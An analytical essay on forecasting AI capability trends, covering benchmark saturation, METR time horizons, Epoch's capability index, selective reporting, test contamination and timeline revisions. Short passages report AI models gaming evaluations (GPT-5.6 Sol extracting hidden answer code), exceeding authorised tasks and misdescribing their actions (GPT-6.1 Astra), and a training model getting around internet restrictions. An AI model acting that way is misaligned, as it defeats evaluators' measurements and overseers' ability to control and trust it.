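Even a test that never changes becomes less informative as models approach full marks. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark and its successors improve in ability by equal steps. If score rises with ability along a typical S-shaped curve, the scores might be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3, which looks like a slowdown even though progress is steady.

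The same ceiling can hide an acceleration. If the pace doubles after the model that scores 88%, the next model scores 98%. That gain of 10 points is smaller than the previous gain of 15, so progress appears to slow. Faulty questions lower the ceiling, because even a perfect model can't reach full marks. At the bottom of the curve, by contrast, steady progress looks like a sudden acceleration once models begin to solve a few problems.

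METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Too few failures remain to show where the fitted curve crosses 50%, so a handful of results can move the estimate by a large factor. The series doesn't flatten near this ceiling as a percentage would, because a time horizon has no fixed maximum.

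OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large that factor can be. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
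| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If the horizon had doubled every 89 days after Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a model released in July would have reached about 40 hours. Progress seems to have stopped under the usual rule, but seems to have accelerated enormously if the cheating attempts are counted as successes. The lowest and highest values are more than a year of progress apart, and METR considers none of the values robust.

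METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as evidence that the trend continued, because METR relied on the trend to reach it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 161.1 on Epoch's index (ECI), slightly below the record at the time, is more independent evidence against a leap.

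METR published newer horizons on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, compared with the earlier 89, but the difference does not show a slowdown because the updated suite includes much longer tasks, so the comparison would again mix two tests.

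### Why old ECI scores keep changing

The ECI has no comparable ceiling, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks. But old scores change, because Epoch estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. When a new model's results change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, the scores of all the other models that took it can change too. Those changes then affect the estimates for other benchmarks.

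New, hard benchmarks cause the most trouble. At first nearly all models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks. A model that does fairly well on one may therefore get too high a capability estimate, which falls once results from stronger models correct the difficulty estimate. The mix of benchmarks also affects the results, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even with the same questions and answers.

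The revisions so far have been modest but large enough to matter. For example, o3-pro's score dropped by about 1.25 points between editions, which equals a month of progress at the current pace.

*A Rosetta Stone* also tested how well the method detects an acceleration in simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. When the simulated pace never changed, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data).

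That false-alarm rate leaves a lot of doubt after an alarm. If the chance of a real acceleration was 20% beforehand and the method never misses one, an alarm raises that chance to only about 40%. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

### Remedies and what they cost

Forecasters can easily recompute the whole ECI series after a revision, including every smoothed value and tracking signal, because Epoch publishes all the scores together. This may be impossible for a test that models have to retake. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. It also had to keep the original values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 still combines results from two task suites. Recomputing a series also removes the evidence of what a forecaster could have known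 at the time, so anyone who wants to judge past forecasts needs to save each one with the version of the data it used.

Using several measures protects against a flaw in any one of them. Suppose three independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 60% chance of detecting a real break within a year. Acting on any single alarm raises the false-alarm rate to 14%. Requiring two of the three to agree lowers it to 0.7% and still detects 65% of real breaks. In practice the gain is smaller, because the measures are based on the same models and often the same benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone*, capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon, so the two are far from independent.

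The measures may also disagree because they cover different things. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's version has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, so the higher rate isn't clear evidence of acceleration.

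Data from real work can suggest slower progress than METR's measure does. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. In OpenAI's own research, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they give to AI as the models improved. If they moved on to harder work, the success rates would understate progress.

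Finally, the forecast interval should include measurement error. A standard calculation that treats the 13 published record scores as exact gives a 90% interval of 167.3 to 172.6 for a new frontier model on 1 January 2027. Epoch's interval from resampled scores, 166.2 to 176.4, is almost twice as wide. The scatter around the line already reflects errors that differ between models, but not errors that tilt the whole line, which resampling can pick up.

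The wider interval makes real breaks harder to detect. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 was about 3 points above the upper limit of the narrow interval, which would have made it strong evidence of a break. But it was close to the upper limit of Epoch's interval, so a forecaster who allows for measurement error would need at least one more strong model before concluding that the trend had broken.

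## What happens when developers choose what is released, tested and reported?

A wider forecast interval allows for random measurement error, but not for developers' decisions about which models to release, which tests to train for and which results to publish. Smoothing, tracking signals and break tests all assume that the next value will be reported whatever it is, as rainfall is. But AI developers attract customers and investors with high scores, sometimes have reasons to prefer low ones, and can withhold a model.

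### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also uses contests collected from the live site to trace who was testing unreleased models. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Arena published scores only for the versions that developers released.

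The best of several scores has probably been raised by chance, like a record on the ECI. If the scores of equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of $s$, the best score is on average $0.56s$ too high with two versions, $1.54s$ with ten and $2.0s$ with 27.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena's *Our response* correctly points out that the identical copies' scores are within each other's margins of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck.

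Arena also disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the result depends entirely on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. That implies an $s$ of about 5. In the live experiment, the margins of error of about 20 points suggest an $s$ nearer 10, so the best of 27 equal versions would start about 20 points too high. (Both sides have an interest here. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.)

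As Arena says, new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. A developer who picks the version voters like best therefore keeps that advantage, even if that version is no better at anything else.

Arena has since tightened its rules. In its reply, it promised that if more than 10 models had been in testing at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Its policy (Arena, 2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes any model that is not public within two weeks of its score. This addresses what happened with Llama 4. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its entry to please human voters (in a statement reproduced by Willison, 2025). But Arena still publishes results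 only for publicly available models. Willison, a software developer, argues that hiding the rejected versions' scores also hides how well developers are doing at building useful models.

Selection distorts a trend mainly when the amount of selection changes. If every developer always publishes the best of ten versions, all the scores are too high by about the same amount and the slope is still right. If a developer goes from testing one version to testing 27, its published score gets a one-off increase of $2s$, which looks like a level shift. If developers privately test more versions every year, progress seems faster than it is.

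### A false alarm in five reports

Suppose capability grows exactly as forecast and the test results scatter evenly around the trend line, but developers publish only results above it. Every forecast error is then positive, so the sum of the errors equals the sum of their sizes. Brown's signal divides the first by the average size, which gives

$$C_n = \frac{e_1+\dots+e_n}{(|e_1|+\dots+|e_n|)/n} = n$$

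The signal rises by one with each report and passes the usual limit of 4 at the fifth, although capability growth has not changed. Trigg's signal takes a little longer, passing 0.5 at about the seventh report if $\beta$ is 0.1, $E$ starts at 0 and $M$ starts at the right value.

In practice, developers publish some disappointing results. Let $r$ be the chance that they publish a result below the line, divided by the chance that they publish one above it. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average published error is

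$$0.8\,\sigma\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

The next table uses a $\sigma$ of 2 ECI points. The last column shows when the average upward drift would take Brown's signal past 4, though chance can make the actual crossing earlier or later.

| $r$ | Published results above the line | Average published error | Report at which the drift passes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | never |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 13th |
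| 0.2 | 83% | 1.1 | 7th |
| 0 | 100% | 1.6 | 5th |

Under constant selection, the average error stays the same over time, but after a slope change it keeps growing. A forecaster who steepens the line after an alarm caused by selection therefore turns a bias of a point or two into one that grows every year. Selection is harder to distinguish from a small level shift, which also produces errors of constant average size. Strict selection leaves a cluster of errors just above the line and none below it, while a level shift leaves some below, but it takes dozens of results to see this difference reliably.

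### When models have seen the test

Training can also raise a score without a matching gain in ability. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each based on a real fix to open-source software, with automated tests to check the model's solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The tests often required a detail, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned.

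That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge should have stalled at around 84%. The best score was already rising more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A forecaster could easily have mistaken this slowdown for slower progress in programming.

OpenAI also found a bias in the other direction, which raises scores. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the tasks or their official solutions from memory. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Some of these successes may have been good guesses, but there are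 enough of them to make the recent trend on this benchmark nearly useless.

Test tasks can end up in training data without any cheating, because they come from public code that developers collect in bulk. Training towards a test can also be deliberate, as with Meta's customised entry on Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and no human voters, so the result may not carry over to its own leaderboard. Many cases fall between accidental and deliberate, such as heavy training on programming because customers pay for it.

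A forecaster can correct an inflated score without knowing whether the developer meant to inflate it, but knowing the intent helps predict how the bias will change. Accidental exposure to test questions tends to grow while a test is online and drops when new questions replace the old ones. Developers who deliberately target tests move to whichever test attracts the most attention.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports this rise, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the automated tests were too strict and lowered scores, while others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing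 else would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The audit looked for faulty tasks, not leaked solutions, so it doesn't show how much exposure to leaked solutions contributed to the rise.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Withholding a model biases the public series downwards. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Epoch AI at first released no official score for it. Forecasters who used only the public index therefore had no value for the model. Outside estimates put it on Epoch's existing trend, while Anthropic's own index showed a jump.

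OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI had already slowed the release of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety tests, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

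Developers made these decisions for safety reasons, but the decisions also left gaps in the data, and the gaps aren't random. A developer is most likely to hold back its newest and strongest models, so filling a gap with the average of the neighbouring scores would underestimate frontier capability.

The next table shows how a delay in releases affects the monitoring methods. Capability grows by 3.5 ECI points every quarter, but the leading developer releases nothing in the second and third quarters. The forecast gain stays at 3.5, and Page's rule uses the same allowance (0.625) and threshold (5) as before.

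| Quarter | True gain | Published gain | Error | Page's sum for a slowdown | Page's sum for an acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 5.8 (alarm) | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | +7.0 | 0 | 6.4 (alarm) |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster gets two false alarms, one for a slowdown and one for an acceleration. An adaptive forecast would do even worse, because it would lower the expected pace during the quiet period and raise it too far after the release. Comparing the level of the series with the old trend line is more informative. The frontier falls 7 points behind the line and then returns to it, whereas a real jump would take it above the line.

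A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it does little harm, since it moves the whole series later without changing its slope. Such gaps are not new, as The Indian Express mentions that METR's data on Anthropic include an unreleased model from 2022. A changing delay is more of a problem because it distorts the slope. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the public series shows only eight months of progress in those twelve months, so a true pace of 14 points a year looks like 9.3. If the delay shrinks back to two months the following year, the same pace looks like 18.7.

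### Self-reports with a purpose

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

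METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. So Anthropic was probably right, but its report gave outsiders poor grounds for believing the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence.

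Both the miscounted answer and the gap in the argument make AI's effect on research look smaller. In other settings, the same company's figures may make it look larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, though that is one straightforward reading of the company's staff poll. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors tend to reward fast progress.

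There is no evidence that Anthropic deliberately distorted either figure. Staff who like a new tool may overrate it without any encouragement. But a forecaster can't correct all self-reports with one standard discount, because a company has an incentive to overstate capabilities if it wants to show rapid progress and to understate them if it wants to show low risk, and the same company may want to show both.

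### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In its popular form, *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A benchmark score tracks ability fairly well while nobody is trying to raise the score for its own sake. Once customers choose models by their scores, developers have a reason to raise them in easier ways than by improving the model.

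Thresholds that trigger safety duties create the opposite pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by risk, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had to delay the release and limit the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. A developer who wanted to avoid such delays and limits could test less thoroughly or stop improving a model just short of the threshold. Scores would then bunch below the threshold and make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this with Astra, since it announced the crossing itself. Still, anyone forecasting when a company will declare a threshold crossed has to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' capabilities.

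In 1976 another economist, Robert Lucas, made a related argument, now called the *Lucas critique*. A relationship estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, unemployment used to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect the higher prices and agree to higher wages, leaving unemployment where it was.

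Epoch's trend of 14 ECI points a year describes how fast the frontier moved while developers competed under the rules and incentives of 2024 to 2026. Goodhart's law implies that the score may stop tracking ability. The Lucas critique implies that ability itself may grow at a different rate if governments or developers change the rules, even if the score measures it accurately.

### Slowdowns that developers choose

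Developers announced several slowdowns in 2026. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Later that month OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running tool-using versions of its most powerful models until it had added precautions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this followed an incident on 20 September, in which a model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

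A pause causes a downward level shift, while a lasting slowdown causes a slope change. If all leading developers stopped for two months and then resumed at the old pace, the frontier would stay 2.3 points below its old trend line. That gap is little more than the typical error of one score, so a forecaster might never detect it from the scores alone. If an agreement cut the pace by a third, the gap would reach 4.7 points after one year and 9.3 after two. OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations, so it could delay the scores that would reveal its effect.

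The announcements have not yet produced a visible slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was well above Epoch's trend line. But it came from Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and much of the work on a model is finished months before its release. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how the autumn's decisions affected progress.

No smoothing method can predict this kind of break from past scores, but company statements and politics may give a forecaster useful information about it. Forecasters should therefore state which policy they assume. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027 and, if extended, 184 a year later. A six-month pause by all the leading developers would lower the later figure to 177. If the forecaster gives such a pause a 30% chance, the weighted average of the two forecasts is 181.9, a value that neither policy would produce. Publishing 184, 177 and the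 30% separately is more useful, particularly to a government deciding whether to ask for a pause.

Making separate forecasts with and without a pause also lets us judge them fairly. Suppose a forecaster warns of a dangerous capability in 2027, and developers respond by pausing. The capability then arrives late and the warning looks wrong, even though it may have been right about what would have happened without the pause. With both forecasts, we can compare the result with the one that assumed a pause.

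### Which remedies help?

Independent testing prevents developers from picking the test conditions or miscounting the results, and it can confirm honest reports. For example, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But reproducing a result doesn't show whether the model had already seen the questions. Independent testers can also cause breaks in trend. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its test software in February 2026, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.

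Testers also depend on developers for access. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reposts METR's account of testing internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. This is a reasonable compromise for judging risk, but it still leaves a selection problem for estimating a trend, because a company could withhold the most informative numbers, much as Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November assessment.

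Private test sets reduce exposure because developers can't collect the questions from published sources. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, points out that private evaluators hide some or all of their process. Outsiders then can't check for faulty questions, as OpenAI's engineers did when they found the problems in both SWE-bench sets. Developers can also obtain private questions during testing. Singh and colleagues note that a developer who runs its own model for Arena can collect every prompt that Arena sends it. The same would apply to a private test unless the developer agreed not to keep the questions or the testers ran the model on their own computers. A sensible compromise would be to publish questions after retiring them, so that others can check their quality.

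Dating models by when they finished training, instead of when they were released, removes the false jump in the delay example, and all five gains return to 3.5 points. However, forecasters can make this correction only after the developer reveals the model's score and training date, so it can't prevent the false slowdown alarm while the model is secret, and it can't help if the developer never discloses the model. Developers also often keep training a model after the main run, so they would need to agree on what counts as finished.

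A fixed reporting schedule would help more. On the first day of every quarter, each developer could report its best internal model's score on a test chosen in advance, whether or not it planned to release the model. The record would then include disappointing quarters as well as good ones, and the forecast errors could cancel out again. Anthropic has already shown METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, so such reporting is feasible. The main obstacle is that developers may not want rivals to know how far ahead they are. To avoid revealing this, an independent body could publish only the best score across all developers, which is what most forecasters want. Developers could still train towards the chosen test.

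Until something like this exists, forecasters can model what goes unreported. With the selection ratio $r$ from earlier, selection alone adds an average of $(1-r)/(1+r)$ to Brown's signal with each report. Suppose the signal stands at 5 after nine reports. If the forecaster thinks $r$ is about 0.5, selection accounts for 3 of the 5, and the remaining 2 is well below the limit. If $r$ is 0.8, selection accounts for only 1, and the remaining 4 is at the limit.

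The forecaster can treat release delays in the same way, by repeating the forecast with delays of two and six months and checking whether the apparent break remains. Outsiders can't observe $r$ or the delay. Audits such as the one by Singh and colleagues help a little because they count the private versions, but forecasters mostly have to try a range of values. If the apparent break disappears at a plausible value, they should wait for more evidence before changing the slope.

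## How have forecasters revised their forecasts, and how did they fare?

Since the 2024 break in trend, several groups have published forecasts of AI progress with specific dates and then revised them. They refitted trends, rebuilt models and used judgment, often all at once, and few applied a formula. It can therefore be hard to tell how much of a revision came from new evidence.

### Forecasts for 2025, made just after the break

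Around the end of 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models were a few months old, the newsletter publisher AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year. It got 421 responses, mostly from people early in their careers who expected very capable AI soon. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
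| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts for a year that followed a break. Someone who had dismissed the gains of late 2024 as outliers would probably have forecast much less progress. The respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced o3 at about that time, and o3 had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24%.

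The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, which may be partly because some of the test's questions were faulty. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held scores down to about 80%. OpenAI's later audit found enough of them to limit a model with no inside knowledge of the test to around 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

On Cybench, the forecasters expected a gain of 27 points, but the actual gain was 47. Many thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because the scores might draw scrutiny. Allowing for selective reporting can make a forecast worse if the forecaster guesses the direction wrong.

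Revenue was the largest miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even from a corrected $6.4 billion, Epoch estimates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple. Respondents also gave chances of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction, and all three ratings rose. The average squared error of those probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three related questions are a very small sample.

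Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later did about equally well on one-year benchmark forecasts. We therefore can't use a good record on those forecasts to decide whose long-range forecast to trust.

### A doubling time cut from 8 months to 4.7

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over two years, the old estimate implies an 8-fold increase in task length and the new one a 34-fold increase.

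AISI reported that two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, but said it was unclear whether they represented a new, faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These results make a measurement fluke less likely, but they don't show whether the break is a level shift or a slope change.

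AISI reported the surprise without changing the slope, which seems right for two models released close together. If the trend really did steepen, a forecast based on 4.7 months was too low from the day it appeared, but readers who needed more caution could make their own allowance because AISI had reported the surprise. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which makes a lasting change more plausible, but that finding covers different tasks and only one company.

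### How a better model moved the dates later

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published the most detailed record of revisions. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The forecasts by two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, use several milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the work of a company's coders if all were as good as the best, 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast |
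| Automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the five years roughly as follows:

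| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came directly from time horizons growing more slowly than predicted. Most of the rest came from correcting the old model, which had a programming error and assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. The forecast dates therefore moved much later even though the ECI frontier kept climbing at its new, faster pace that year. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model can be too optimistic even when progress is fast.

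Kokotajlo thought companies had sped up progress in 2024 by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they couldn't keep doing at the same rate once it took up most of their training compute. He therefore considered a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, though the two-year limit was still a year away.

### Three revisions towards earlier dates

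The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the previous shift in April by moving the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend and partly because METR's new task suite gave a faster trend. The second reason reflects a change in measurement as much as new information about AI.

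Kokotajlo also used his judgment to lower the requirement for an automated coder. He had assumed it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he changed this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. In a simple extrapolation, that is roughly a third of his revision. Evidence from this one model therefore affected the forecast twice, as a point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement, though both effects may be justified.

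By August the group wanted to depend less on METR's horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods, one based on revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all. With $u$ for today's uplift, $u^*$ for the uplift an automated coder would give and $D$ for the doubling time, the wait is

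$$D\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The gap is 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

The doubling time depends on how the forecaster treats Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff surveys put the uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later with Mythos Preview, at 4, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Lifland and colleagues instead dated Mythos Preview to when Anthropic's long-run trend would have reached its level, and got 3.5 months. The formula gives spring 2027 for a doubling time of 2 months and November 2027 for 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the uplift was growing more slowly.

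All three methods gave him similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same person chose the inputs to all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. His overall median moved about seven months earlier than in April, to November 2027, and Lifland's moved about five months earlier, to January 2030. Their ranges were wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070.

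The largest revision of 2026 followed METR's report on Anthropic. The report's estimates implied that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high in November 2026. That distribution came directly from the model, so the 4% was not quite Kokotajlo's personal forecast. Five days after METR's report, all six authors said that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

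They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent progress in choosing good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
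| Keep only the model's simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The earliest date came from the model whose forecast had just proved too slow. If fewer than 4% of its simulations reached 1.7 by November, those that remain after filtering have unusually aggressive settings, which determine the forecast for 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the remaining simulations.

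The filter also treats the speed-up of 1.7 as known, although it is a noisy measurement. Suppose the forecaster's old distribution was centred on 1.25 and gave a 4% chance to 1.7 or more. If we treat METR's range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3, as a 90% interval and work in logarithms, the formula for weighing a noisy measurement gives the new figure a weight of about 0.32, and the revised estimate is 1.4 rather than 1.7. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, cites an estimate that a true speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 would put superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

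This calculation only suits a forecaster who still trusts the old distribution. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong, though they couldn't establish why, and forecasters who distrust their model should let new data move their estimate further. The size of the November revision therefore depended mostly on whether they attributed the surprise to METR's measurement or to their own model.

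### New data, a new model or a new question?

A forecaster can separate the effect of new data from the effect of changed assumptions by running the old model on the new data, then running the new model on the same data. The first step shows how much the data changed the forecast, and the second shows how much the assumptions did.

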